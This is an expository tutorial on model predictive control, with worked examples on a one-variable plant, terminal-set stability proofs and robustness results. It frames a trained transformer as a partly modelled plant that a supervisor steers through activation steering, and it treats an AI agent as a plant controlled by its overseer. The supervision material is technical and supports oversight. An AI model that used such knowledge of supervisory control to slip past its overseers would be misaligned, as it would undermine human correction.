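# Model-based feedback control of trained neural networks whose dynamics are only partly known

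## What is being controlled, and what does the supervisor know about it?

Control theory is the study of how to choose a system's inputs so that it behaves as desired. Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots are familiar applications. In model-based control, the controller uses a mathematical description of the system to predict the effects of candidate inputs, then chooses one with a good predicted result. The description is never complete, so the controller also measures what the system actually did and corrects its next choice. Engineers in the chemical industry built the first such predictive controllers in the 1970s. Work that combines control theory with large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, is much younger. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) dates its acceleration to 2023. A neural network is a program built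 from many simple arithmetic steps, and an automatic training procedure sets its numerical parameters, the weights, from example data.

### Plant, model and state

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is a machine, a patient or a neural network. They use "model" only for the controller's description of how the plant responds to inputs. Machine-learning researchers call the trained network itself a model, which can cause confusion because a network may be either the plant or a description of another plant.

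The state is the set of variables that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determines what the plant will do from now on. Take a quadcopter that moves only up and down, an example from the lecture notes of Johansson (2025), in *Linear quadratic and model predictive control*. Its state is its height and its vertical velocity. The input, which the controller may change at each step, is the lift of the rotors minus the weight of the craft. A gust of wind would be a disturbance: it moves the plant, and the controller does not choose it. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put all of this into one line,

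$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $k$ counts the steps, $x$ is the state, $u$ the input and $w$ the disturbance.

A constraint is a limit that the state or the input must respect at every step, such as the maximum lift of the rotors or the ceiling of the room. Brunke and colleagues classify constraints by how strongly the controller guarantees them. Hard constraints always hold, probabilistic constraints hold with at least a chosen probability, and violating a soft constraint only adds a penalty to the objective that the controller tries to minimise. Limits on the input are typically hard, since a motor cannot exceed its maximum force.

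### A plant with one number as its state

Much of what makes control difficult already appears in a plant whose state is a single number:

$$x_{\text{next}} = a\,x + u, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

The target is zero, $x$ is the deviation from it in either direction, and the input can change $x$ by at most 1 per step. In the controller's model, $a = 1.2$. If that value is right and nobody intervenes, the deviation grows by a fifth at each step, so a deviation of 0.5 becomes about 3.1 after ten steps and 19 after twenty. Johansson notes that for any plant of this form, the deviation dies out by itself if $|a|$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if $|a|$ is above 1.

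The cap on the input determines how far the state can move from zero and still be brought back. At $x = 5$ the strongest opposing input only holds the state in place, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so the controller can reduce a deviation only if it is smaller than 5. In general, this limit is $1/(a-1)$, where $a$ is the factor by which the state grows at each step without input. Johansson finds the same pattern in a plant that doubles its state at each step under the same cap. The limit there is 1, and states that start inside it return to zero while those that start outside it diverge.

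The target is stable if the state stays as close to it as one likes, provided that it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the state also converges to it. Suppose the controller applies $u = -0.7x$, cut off at the cap. For deviations up to about 1.4, the control stays within the cap and the plant follows $x_{\text{next}} = 0.5x$. The deviation therefore halves at each step, making the target asymptotically stable. Engineers usually prove asymptotic stability with a Lyapunov function, a non-negative measure of distance from the target that decreases at every step. Here $x^2$ works because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

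An invariant set is a set of states that the system, under a given control law, never leaves once inside. The interval from −5 to 5 is invariant under the capped rule. A plant can be within its limits now and outside them at the next step. In Johansson's example, a system with two state variables converges to zero from every starting state, and each variable is required to stay between −1 and 1. From the permitted state (1, 1), the system moves in one step to (1.2, 0.6), where the first variable exceeds its limit. To keep a plant within its limits permanently, a supervisor has to find an invariant set that lies wholly inside them and keep the state there.

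Plants that diverge when left alone need particular caution. Stein (2003) pointed out that such a plant depends on its controller at all times, and that even a working controller stabilises it only within some region. In the one-number plant, that region ends at 5. Stein attributed the 1989 landing crash of a prototype Swedish Gripen fighter and the Chernobyl reactor accident partly to their control systems. A plant is also harder to control the faster it diverges. A broomstick balanced on the palm falls faster the shorter it is, and a human hand can follow movements only up to roughly two cycles per second. Stein calculated that the difficulty rises steeply once the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half.

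### Open loop and feedback

A controller works in closed loop, or by feedback, if it measures the output it is meant to control and uses the measurement to compute the next input. If it does not measure that output, it works in open loop. Suppose a sensor on the one-number plant gives the starting state as 2, and an open-loop controller uses its model to compute the full schedule of inputs as −1, −1, −0.816, and zero from then on. In the model, this brings the state to exactly zero and keeps it there. If the true starting state is 2.01, the schedule does not correct the error of 0.01, which the plant multiplies by 1.2 at each step. After 35 steps the state is 5.9, past the point of recovery, even though the model's value of $a$ is exactly right. The feedback rule $u = -0.7x$ would have removed the initial error along with the rest of the deviation.

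Feedback is therefore useful even when the model is good, although correcting for a bad model is a large part of its use. Dahleh and Verghese, in *Robust Stability in SISO Systems*, observe that mathematical models of plants are almost never perfect, and count reducing the resulting errors among the main reasons for closing the loop. Receding-horizon control turns an open-loop schedule into feedback by planning several steps ahead, applying only the first input, and then planning again from a new measurement. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to the textbook by Åström and Murray, lists among the drawbacks of feedback that it can carry sensor noise into the plant and that a badly designed loop can itself cause instability.

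### What the model can lack

The University of Sheffield's teaching material on control describes uncertainty as what we "do not know, cannot measure, cannot model or cannot predict". These four gaps call for different remedies.

Unknown parameters are the mildest kind of uncertainty. The equation has the right form, but a number in it is wrong or varies. Brunke and colleagues mention a robot carrying a payload whose mass distribution is unknown. In the one-number plant, the true $a$ might be 1.3, which would put the edge of recovery at 3.3 instead of the 5 calculated from the model.

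Omitted dynamics are parts of the plant's behaviour that are missing from the model's equation. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance* gives ignorance and a wish for simplicity as reasons for leaving them out. Suppose that inputs to the one-number plant take effect one step late and the model has no such delay. Adjusting $a$ cannot add the delay to the model. According to the model, the rule $u = -1.2x$ is ideal because it would bring any small deviation to zero in one step. On the delayed plant, the same rule turns a deviation of 0.5 into an oscillation that goes above 1 and below -1 and never dies down.

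Some states cannot be measured directly. A supervisor can calculate the velocity of Johansson's quadcopter from successive heights, but it cannot recover the height from velocity readings alone, however many it has. When the available readings are sufficient, an observer can estimate the unmeasured states. It uses the model to predict the next reading, then corrects its estimate of the state in proportion to the difference between the predicted and actual readings.

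Outside disturbances remain even when the model of the plant is exact. With $u = -0.7x$, a constant push of 0.1 per step on the one-number plant makes the state settle at 0.2 instead of zero.

These gaps can produce the same sensor reading. Suppose the state is 1 and the input is −0.7. The model predicts 0.5, but the sensor shows 0.6. Perhaps $a$ is 1.3, perhaps something pushed the plant by 0.1, or perhaps the sensor is off. We cannot determine the cause from a single reading, but it matters because at $x = 3$ a wrong $a$ would produce an error of 0.3, while the push would still add only 0.1. Brunke and colleagues write the true dynamics as a nominal part, which reflects prior knowledge, plus an unknown part to be learned from data. They stress that any safety guarantee comes from the assumptions in the problem formulation. One such assumption might be a bound on the size of the unknown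 part.

### Where a trained network can sit

A trained network can serve as the controller's predictive model. An engineer who lacks accurate equations for a furnace or a robot records how it responds to inputs and trains a network to predict its next state, or only the part of that state that the nominal equations miss. The plant is still the furnace or robot, and the network's prediction errors are the model mismatch.

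A network can also be the controller, with a supervisor above it. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), the learning controller can act freely while the state is in the interior of a suitable invariant set, and at the boundary a different control law takes over to keep the state inside. The supervisor has to model the robot, including a bound on the unknown part of its dynamics, but not how the network chooses its actions. A looser bound leaves the network a smaller region in which to act. Researchers have begun to use language models as controllers too. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites earlier tests in which they performed about as well as receding-horizon control and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but describes systematic evaluation as still limited.

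Finally, the network can be the plant. The supervisor then tries to change the network's own behavior, for instance to make it write less abusive text, and the control inputs are whatever the supervisor may change while the network runs. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) likens choosing prompts to open-loop control, and contrasts it with methods that read the network's internal values and adjust them as it writes. Here the supervisor must model the dynamics of the network itself. An AI agent that operates a computer on someone's behalf is both the controller of the computer and the plant that its overseer controls.

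### A transformer as a partly modelled plant

Most large language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. The program cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, a small network transforms every vector separately, and the layer adds the results to the vectors it received. The vectors that a layer computes are its activations. The network uses the last layer's activation at the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

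Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write the passage through the layers as a control problem:

$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k.$$

The state $z_k$ is the activation at the final token, $\phi_k$ is the computation of layer $k$, and the input $u_k$ is a vector that the supervisor adds to the activation, which is called activation steering. Each step in this equation is one layer, so a full run covers a single token. For planning, Skifstad and colleagues leave out the outer loop, in which each new token becomes part of the next input text, and suggest that one could treat the random choice of token as a disturbance.

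Whoever holds the network knows every weight in $\phi_k$, so the equation has no unknown quantity comparable to the mass of a payload. With the same text and the same random draws, a computer can replay the run and record every activation, but this gives the result for only one text. A controller has to compare inputs that nobody has tried, and it cannot run them all because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 continuations of 100 tokens. It needs a description short enough to compute with. Skifstad and colleagues had the exact weights but still replaced each layer with a linear approximation, because they judged optimal control over the exact dynamics to be slow or intractable. In the terms used for machines, the approximation's errors are omitted dynamics, here omitted on purpose, and Skifstad and colleagues derive worst-case bounds on their effect.

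The supervisor also has no direct measurement of the traits it is meant to control, such as abuse or untruth, because no entry in the activation vector is labelled with them. Skifstad and colleagues estimate a direction for each trait by averaging the activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. They acknowledge that other traits can affect the resulting measurement. The trait is therefore like an unmeasured state, even though every number in the network is recorded.

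Once a person acts on the text or a software tool executes a command in it, the plant includes that person or tool, for which there are no weights to consult. Their responses return to the network as disturbances in the form of new text. Nosrati and colleagues accordingly find that traditional methods of analysis give only partial insight into language models. Nobody has proved, though, that a compact description is impossible, and the linear approximation of Skifstad and colleagues is a fragment of one. They found that a layer responds to small changes in much the same way across the different activations that occur in use. Their approximation covers the computation of one token, but the behaviour that a supervisor worries about usually unfolds over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

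## How does receding-horizon control work, and what guarantees it when the model is right?

Receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control (MPC), chooses each input by solving an optimisation problem over the next few steps. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, dates the concept to a 1963 paper by Propoi, but computers were too slow for it until the 1970s. "Nominal" means the difference between the model and the plant is small enough to neglect. Even then, a receding-horizon controller can make a plant diverge or run it into its limits, so designers add conditions that prevent both.

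### The planning problem and the loop

The designer chooses a horizon $N$, which is the number of steps in each plan, and a stage cost $\ell(x,u)$, which charges every step for its distance from the target and for the size of its input. A terminal cost $V_f$ charges the last state of the plan, and a terminal set $X_f$ is a region in which the plan must end. From the measured state $x$, the controller solves

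$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + V_f(x_N)$$

subject to $x_0 = x$, the model $x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i)$, the limits on every $x_i$ and $u_i$, and $x_N \in X_f$. Here $i$ counts steps inside the plan. A plan is feasible if it meets all these requirements, and a state is feasible if at least one feasible plan starts from it.

The controller then applies $u_0$ and discards the other inputs. One step later it measures the state again and solves the same problem from there. The end of the plan, called the horizon, therefore moves one step further into the future each time, which gives receding-horizon control its name.

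The controller computes $N$ inputs, applies only the first, and then plans again. Ideally the plan would have no end, but Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) explain in *Model Predictive Control* that this infinite-horizon problem is intractable for most nonlinear plants with constraints. Repeated short plans are a substitute. Dynamic programming instead works backwards from the end of the plan to find the best input for every possible state. This gives a complete control rule, but it becomes impractical beyond a handful of state variables. Receding-horizon control computes the same rule only at the states the plant actually visits.

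### Planning two steps ahead

Take the one-number plant again, $x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$. Let each step cost $x^2 + u^2$, let the final state cost $x^2$, and plan two steps ahead with no terminal set. The total cost is

$$J = x_0^2 + u_0^2 + x_1^2 + u_1^2 + x_2^2.$$

We can solve this backwards, starting with the last input. Given $x_1$, that input affects only $u_1^2 + (1.2x_1 + u_1)^2$, which is smallest at $u_1 = -0.6x_1$. The minimum total from $x_1$ onwards is then $1.72x_1^2$. The first input therefore has to minimise $u_0^2 + 1.72(1.2x_0 + u_0)^2$, which gives $u_0 = -0.759x_0$. When this exceeds the cap, the best permitted input is the cap itself, so the controller's rule is $u = -0.759x$, clipped at ±1.

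From $x = 2$ the rule gives an input of −1.52, but the input applied is −1, which takes the state to 1.4. The initial plan had a second input of −0.84. At 1.4 the controller plans again, with a horizon that ends one step later, and applies −1 instead. The state falls to 0.68, then to 0.30 and 0.13. The controller revised its plan even though the model was perfect and nothing unexpected had happened, because the initial plan ended too early to penalize the deviation that remained at its end.

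Rawlings and colleagues solve the same problem for the plant $x_{\text{next}} = x + u$ and get the control $u = -0.6x$, with the same clipping. They note that the target happens to be stable in this simple case, but that the terminal cost and terminal set often need careful design.

### LQR and PID

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) solves a related problem once, before the plant starts running. It assumes a linear model, a quadratic cost, an infinite horizon and no constraints. In the one-number plant, suppose that the best plan of some length costs $p\,x^2$. If we add a step at the front, the best first input is $-1.2p/(1+p)$ times the state, and the cost coefficient changes from $p$ to $1 + 1.44p/(1+p)$. Starting from the terminal cost, $p = 1$, the gain (the size of this multiplier) is 0.6 for a one-step plan, then 0.759, 0.788 and 0.793 as steps are added. It converges to the LQR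 gain, 0.794.

With several state variables, the model is $x_{\text{next}} = Ax + Bu$ and the stage cost is $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, where the capital letters are matrices. The same recursion settles at a matrix $P$ that satisfies the Riccati equation,

$$P = Q + A^\top P A - A^\top P B\,(R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A,$$

and the feedback is $u = -Kx$ with $K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$. Rawlings and colleagues prove that this feedback brings the state to zero if the inputs can move the state anywhere and the cost penalises every state variable and every input.

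While the plant runs, LQR needs only one matrix multiplication per step. This suits plants with very many state variables, and Skifstad and colleagues use it for the layers of a transformer. But LQR does not account for limits. At $x = 4$ it gives an input of −3.2, more than three times the cap. Clipping the input does no harm in the one-number plant. With several state variables or with limits on the state, a clipped LQR rule may carry the plant over a limit that an earlier correction would have avoided. A receding-horizon controller includes the limits in its optimisation problem, but must solve that problem at every step.

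PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control is older and simpler, and many factories and household devices use it. The input is the sum of three terms, which are proportional to the current deviation, the accumulated past deviations, and the deviation's rate of change. The rule $u = -0.7x$ is a PID controller with only the proportional term. Adding a suitable integral term would remove the lasting offset of 0.2 that a constant push caused under that rule, because the accumulated sum keeps changing the input until the deviation is zero. An engineer can tune a PID controller by trial without a model. However, the controller does not predict the state, so it cannot check whether the plant will still be able to stop before a limit.

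### Failures with a perfect model

With a horizon of $N = 1$ and no terminal cost, the controller minimises $x_0^2 + u_0^2$. It cannot change the measured state $x_0$, so the best input is zero. The same holds at every later step, so the state grows by a fifth per step even though each plan is optimal. Adding either a terminal cost of $x^2$ or a second step to the plan fixes this, because the objective then includes the state that the input produces. Both changes give the rule $u = -0.6x$, again with clipping.

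Optimal plans can destabilise a plant that would settle if left alone. Rawlings and colleagues show this with a plant of two state variables, where the second is the previous value of the first. Almost all of the penalty is on the difference between the second variable and two thirds of the first, and the input is barely penalised. Holding that difference at zero makes the first variable grow by half at every step. A small additional penalty on both variables adds up as they grow, but a five-step plan is too short for this to matter. The resulting controller makes the state grow by about 31% per step, even though the plan also penalises its final state. With a seven-step plan the state shrinks by about 1% per step, and with an infinite horizon it shrinks by about a third. Rawlings and colleagues quote Kalman's complaint from 1960 that engineers often wrongly assumed an optimal controller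 must be stable.

Limits on the state can cause a different failure. Suppose that the one-number plant must stay within $|x| \le 6$ and the controller plans five steps ahead from $x = 5.2$, without a terminal set. If it applies the strongest opposing input throughout, the state goes through 5.24, 5.29, 5.35, 5.41 and 5.50. These are all within the limit, so the plan is feasible. But even the strongest input cannot bring the state back from above 5, and by the ninth step the state is at least 6.03, whatever the controller does. The controller finds a feasible plan at the start and after each of the first three steps. After the fourth step, at 5.41, no five-step plan stays within the limit, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

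A longer horizon only moves the problem to other starting states. A nine-step plan would have revealed the violation from 5.2, but from 5.01 the violation comes at the 26th step, so a 25-step plan is still feasible. Making the limit a soft constraint does not prevent the violation either. A state limit then cannot make the planning problem unsolvable, as Rawlings and colleagues note, but from 5.2 the plant would still pass 6 at the ninth step, with no error message.

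### Terminal set and terminal cost

The usual remedy is to require that every plan end somewhere safe. The designer looks for a terminal set $X_f$ around the target, together with a simple feedback rule $\kappa_f$ that is known to work there. For every state $x$ in $X_f$, three conditions must hold:

- applying $\kappa_f(x)$ at $x$ respects all limits;
- the next state, $f(x,\kappa_f(x))$, is again in $X_f$, which makes $X_f$ an invariant set under this rule;
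- the terminal cost falls by at least the cost of the step, $V_f(f(x,\kappa_f(x))) \le V_f(x) - \ell(x,\kappa_f(x))$.

Adding up the last condition over all future steps shows that $V_f(x)$ is at least as large as the total cost of following $\kappa_f$ forever. The terminal cost therefore never underestimates the cost incurred after the plan ends.

For the one-number plant, we can reuse the rule $u = -0.7x$, which halves the deviation at each step. The terminal set can be the interval from −1.4 to 1.4, where the input is at most 0.98 in magnitude, within the cap, and the next state is at most 0.7 in magnitude, so it stays in the set. A terminal cost of $2x^2$ is sufficient because it falls to $0.5x^2$, and this drop of $1.5x^2$ is at least the step cost of $x^2 + 0.49x^2$. The terminal cost $x^2$ in the two-step example does not satisfy the third condition under any feedback rule. The target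 was still stable there, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary.

With this terminal set, no plan of any length is feasible from 5.2, so the controller reports the problem at the start instead of four steps later. The requirement also excludes states that a controller could bring back to zero. A two-step plan can reach the terminal set only from deviations up to 2.5. The limit rises to 3.55 with five steps, 4.42 with ten, and 4.91 with twenty. At $x = 4$, a five-step controller therefore finds no feasible plan, although the clipped rule from the earlier example would return the state to zero.

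The simplest terminal set is the target itself, with zero terminal cost and zero input. It satisfies all three conditions trivially, but the plan must then arrive exactly at the target within $N$ steps. In the one-number plant, this requirement reduces the reach of a five-step plan to 2.99.

Constructing a terminal cost and terminal set takes more work when the plant is nonlinear. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) describes a standard method that Chen and Allgöwer published in 1998. The engineer linearizes the plant around the target and computes an LQR feedback for a slightly increased stage cost. The Riccati matrix $P$ gives the terminal cost $x^\top P x$, and the terminal set contains all states whose terminal cost is below a threshold. The threshold must be small enough that, within the set, the feedback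 respects the limits and the increase in the stage cost covers the linearization error. The method requires smooth dynamics and a target strictly inside the limits.

A terminal set computed this way is specific to one target. If an operator changes the target while the plant is running, the plant may be unable to reach the new terminal set within $N$ steps, in which case the guarantees no longer hold. Köhler and colleagues review two solutions. One computes the terminal set as a function of the target. The other lets the optimiser choose an intermediate target that the plant can reach and move it gradually towards the operator's target.

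### Why one feasible plan leads to the next

The terminal conditions give recursive feasibility, meaning that if the controller can solve its problem once, it can solve it at every later step. Suppose the best plan at step $k$ has inputs $u_0^*, \dots, u_{N-1}^*$ and predicted states $x_0^*, \dots, x_N^*$, with $x_N^*$ in the terminal set. The controller applies $u_0^*$, and since the model is right, the plant moves to the predicted state, $x_{k+1} = x_1^*$.

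Now shift the old plan by one step. Drop the input that the controller has already used, keep the others, and append the terminal feedback at the end:

$$\tilde{u} = \left(u_1^*,\; u_2^*,\; \dots,\; u_{N-1}^*,\; \kappa_f(x_N^*)\right).$$

Starting from $x_{k+1}$, these inputs take the system through $x_2^*, \dots, x_N^*$, which respect the limits because they were part of a feasible plan. The first terminal condition ensures that the last input respects the limits, and the second ensures that the state it leads to lies in $X_f$. The shifted plan is therefore feasible at step $k+1$, though the optimiser may find a better one. By induction, a feasible plan exists at every later step.

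The failure at 5.2 shows where the argument fails without a terminal set. The first five-step plan ended at 5.50, and one could shift it and append another −1 a few times, but after the fourth step no permitted input could extend the plan within the limit.

### Why the state converges

The shifted plan also gives a bound on the cost. Let $V(x)$ be the cost of the best plan from $x$. Compared with the old plan, the shifted one omits the first stage cost, adds one stage cost at the end and replaces the old terminal cost with a new one. Its total is

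$$V(x_k) - \ell(x_k,u_0^*) + \Big[\,V_f\big(f(x_N^*,\kappa_f(x_N^*))\big) - V_f(x_N^*) + \ell\big(x_N^*,\kappa_f(x_N^*)\big)\Big].$$

By the third terminal condition, the bracket is zero or negative. The best plan at $x_{k+1}$ costs no more than the shifted one, so

$$V(x_{k+1}) \le V(x_k) - \ell(x_k,u_0^*).$$

The cost of the best plan, $V$, thus falls at every step by at least the stage cost, which is positive everywhere except at the target. To be a Lyapunov function, $V$ must also grow with the distance from the target and be small near it. It grows because it includes the stage cost. Inside the terminal set, $V(x)$ is at most $V_f(x)$, so it is small near the target if the target lies in the interior of the set. If the terminal set is a single point, one must separately assume that the cost of reaching it from nearby is small. The target is then asymptotically stable for every state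 from which the first planning problem is feasible.

The bound on the next plan's cost can be tight, as it is for the one-number plant. With $N = 2$, a terminal set extending up to 1.4 and a terminal cost of $2x^2$, the best plan from $x = 2$ applies −1 twice and ends at 0.68, with a total cost of 8.885. The first step accounts for 5 of this, so the next plan's cost can be at most 3.885. The shifted plan from 1.4 applies −1 and then −0.476, with a total cost of 3.880, and the optimiser finds a plan with a cost of 3.866.

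Summing the inequality over all steps also shows that the plant's total cost is at most $V(x_0)$, the predicted cost of the first plan. In the example, the total cost is 8.863, just below the predicted 8.885.

According to Grüne, *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) probably gave the first systematic account of the conditions that this proof needs. Recursive feasibility does not require an optimal plan, and the decrease requires only a plan whose cost is no higher than that of the shifted one. Köhler and colleagues note that most of the guarantees therefore still hold if the optimiser returns a feasible but suboptimal plan. This is useful for nonlinear plants, where the optimiser may find only a local optimum.

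### When a long horizon is enough

Terminal sets are often hard to design, and the requirement to reach them shrinks the set of feasible states. Many researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that don't need terminal sets. These must ensure feasibility and a decrease in cost by other means.

Feasibility is simple to guarantee, without a terminal set, if some permitted input can always keep the plant within the limits once it is there. For the one-number plant, $|x| \le 4$ is such a limit, since from 4 the input −1 leads to 3.8. The limit $|x| \le 6$ is not, because from states between 5 and 6 the plant eventually passes 6 whatever the permitted inputs. Grüne warns that checking this property, let alone constructing limits that have it, is in general very difficult. For controllers whose stage cost penalises distance from the target, he also describes a weaker requirement, that a set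 with this property exist around the target. This guarantees feasibility on regions that grow with the horizon.

As for the cost, Grüne replaces the full decrease with a partial one, $V(x_{k+1}) \le V(x_k) - \alpha\,\ell(x_k,u_0^*)$. Any $\alpha$ above zero is enough for stability. To find $\alpha$, the designer needs numbers $\gamma_i$ such that the best $i$-step plan without terminal cost never costs more than $\gamma_i$ times the cheapest possible stage cost at the same state. Then

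$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(\gamma_N - 1)\prod_{i=2}^{N}(\gamma_i - 1)}{\prod_{i=2}^{N}\gamma_i - \prod_{i=2}^{N}(\gamma_i - 1)}.$$

If the $\gamma_i$ remain bounded as the plans get longer, $\alpha$ approaches 1, so a long enough horizon always works. In the one-number plant, for deviations up to 1.3, where the cap does not affect these plans, $\gamma_2$ is 1.72 and $\gamma_3$ is 1.91. These give $\alpha = 0.48$ for a two-step horizon and $\alpha = 0.77$ for a three-step horizon. Two steps are therefore enough near the target, which agrees with the direct calculation above. The formula underestimates the decrease, since the actual decrease with two steps corresponds to $\alpha = 0.81$. Close to the edge at 5, where the plant recovers very slowly, the bounds $\gamma_i$ are much larger and the formula requires longer plans.

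Such estimates can require horizons much longer than a plant needs. The goal of *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) is to shorten these horizons, because computation grows rapidly with their length.

Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, keep the plan moderately short and multiply the costs of its last $M$ steps by a weight $\lambda$. If the $M$-step problem on its own achieves some $\alpha$ in a small region around the target, a weight of at least $1/\alpha$ makes the weighted tail act as a terminal cost, without requiring a terminal feedback. Their example is a plant with two state variables, one of which doubles at every step without input. Without a terminal cost, plans shorter than six steps fail to stabilise it. They add a six-step tail to a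 ten-step plan and find an $\alpha$ of 0.76, so the weight must be at least 1.31. Raising the weight to 10,000 enlarges the region in which they can certify stability.

The drawback of the larger region is a weaker performance guarantee. Perez and colleagues bound the plant's total cost by $\lambda$ times the best achievable, which is of little use at a weight of 10,000. They also still have to show that the small region around the target exists. Leaving out the terminal set saves the designer some work but still requires some knowledge of how the plant behaves near its target.

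### What the guarantees assume

The proof with terminal conditions rests on seven assumptions.

1. The controller measures the full state. Each plan has to start where the plant actually is. If an observer supplies an estimate instead, the plan starts from a slightly wrong place, and the predicted states no longer coincide with the real ones.

2. The model equals the plant, and no disturbance acts on it. The proof uses this when it takes the next measured state to be the predicted one, $x_{k+1} = x_1^*$. Rawlings and colleagues warn that model mismatch can carry the state out of the region in which the planning problem has a solution, and can lead to instability.

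3. The plant does not change. The designer computes the terminal set and terminal cost in advance for one particular plant. If the growth factor of the one-number plant rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the terminal cost $2x^2$ falls by only $1.28x^2$ per step under the old feedback, less than the $1.49x^2$ that the step costs.

4. The constraints and the cost express what people want. The proof covers the limits that the designer wrote into the problem and convergence to the target that the cost defines. A harmful state that violates none of those limits is as acceptable to the optimiser as any other state of equal cost.

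5. A terminal set exists, with a known feedback that keeps the state inside it and a terminal cost that falls fast enough. Without it, the designer needs a sufficiently long horizon and separate grounds for feasibility.

6. The first planning problem is feasible. Recursive feasibility carries a solution forward from one step to the next, but it cannot produce the first one. At 5.2 in the one-number plant there is none to carry forward.

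7. The controller finishes each plan in time. It need not find the best plan, and if the optimiser runs late, the shifted old plan is a valid substitute as long as the first six assumptions hold. The controller must still have that plan ready before the plant needs its next input.

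## What happens when the plant differs from the model?

Suppose the one-number plant grows by a factor of 1.3 per step while the controller still plans with 1.2. The two-step controller applies $u = -0.759x$, clipped at ±1. Starting from $x = 2$, the state moves to 1.6, 1.08, 0.58 and then 0.32. Under the model, the state would reach 0.13 after the same four steps, so the error in the growth factor only slows the state's return to zero.

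From $x = 4$, the model predicts that the state will be 3.8 after one step. The plant instead goes to 4.2, then to 4.46, 4.80 and 5.24. The controller measures the state and replans at every step, but its input is already at the cap.

The edge of recovery, $1/(a-1)$, is 5 in the model but only 3.33 in the plant. Whether the wrong parameter prevents recovery depends on the deviation $x$. Under full input, the model predicts a drop of $1 - 0.2x$, which is too large by $0.1x$. At 2, the predicted drop is 0.6 and the error is 0.2, so the deviation still shrinks. At 4, the predicted drop is 0.2 and the error is 0.4, so the deviation grows even under full input.

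A terminal set doesn't restore the guarantee. With a terminal set from −1.4 to 1.4, a ten-step controller can plan a path into the set only from states up to 4.42. It finds feasible plans at 4 and 4.2 but none at 4.46, so recursive feasibility fails after two steps. A two-step controller with the same terminal set would find no plan at 4, since it can plan only from states up to 2.5. The true plant can recover from all of those states, but this is luck, because the design didn't allow for a growth factor of 1.3.

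### Inherent robustness and input-to-state stability

A nominal controller is inherently robust if it tolerates small disturbances although its design ignores them. The usual way to make this precise is input-to-state stability. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances*, define it by the inequality

$$|x_k| \le \beta(|x_0|, k) + \gamma\Big(\max_{j<k} |w_j|\Big).$$

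The term $\beta$ depends on the starting state and shrinks to zero as the step $k$ increases. The term $\gamma$ depends on the largest disturbance so far and is zero if there has been no disturbance. The "input" in the name is the disturbance $w$, not the control input.

With a correct model and small deviations, the one-number plant follows $x_{\text{next}} = 0.441x + w$ under the two-step controller. $\beta$ is then $0.441^k|x_0|$, and $\gamma$ is 1.79 times the largest disturbance. Under a constant disturbance of 0.1, the state settles at 0.179.

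The proof reuses the cost of the best plan, $V$, which falls at every step by at least the stage cost if nothing disturbs the plant. A disturbance moves the next state slightly. If $V$ is continuous, this changes $V$ by at most some small amount $\sigma(|w|)$, so that

$$V(x_{k+1}) \le V(x_k) - \ell(x_k,u_k) + \sigma(|w_k|).$$

The cost falls until the stage cost is about $\sigma(|w|)$. Early results therefore required $V$ or the control law to be continuous.

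Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) need neither in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*. They assume that the model and costs are continuous, the inputs are bounded, and the terminal set consists of all states whose terminal cost is below some positive threshold. The terminal feedback moves states from the edge of this set into its interior, so a slightly displaced plan still ends inside the set and remains feasible. Their result also holds when the optimiser returns only a feasible plan that is no worse than the shifted one.

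Their theorem guarantees that, for every bound on the plan's cost, the controller tolerates disturbances up to some size $\delta > 0$, but $\delta$ may be tiny. In the one-number plant with the correct $a = 1.2$, an outward push of $w$ per step moves the edge of recovery from 5 to $(1-w)/0.2$. To keep every deviation up to 4.9 recoverable, the push must be below 0.02, while a push of 0.5 leaves only deviations below 2.5 recoverable. Köhler and Zeilinger point out that if inputs are bounded and disturbances are not, one can in general guarantee robust stability only for plants that settle by themselves.

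Allan and colleagues also replace hard limits on the state with penalties, because a disturbed plant may be unable to stay within those limits.

### Stable controllers with no robustness

Some controllers with a complete stability proof fail under any disturbance at all. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004), in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, collected such cases for nonlinear plants. In a companion paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), they link the failure to state constraints, and to terminal constraints combined with a short horizon. A plant with two state variables shows how the second combination can fail:

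$$x_{1,\text{next}} = x_1(1-u), \qquad x_{2,\text{next}} = |x|\,u, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

Let the stage cost be $|x|^2$, where $|x|$ is the distance of the point $(x_1, x_2)$ from zero, and require a two-step plan to end exactly at zero. If $x_1$ is not zero, the only feasible plan is $u = 1$ followed by $u = 0$. If $x_1$ is zero, the optimal plan is $u = 0$, which reaches zero immediately. The plant therefore moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then to (0, 0), and it needs at most two steps from any other state.

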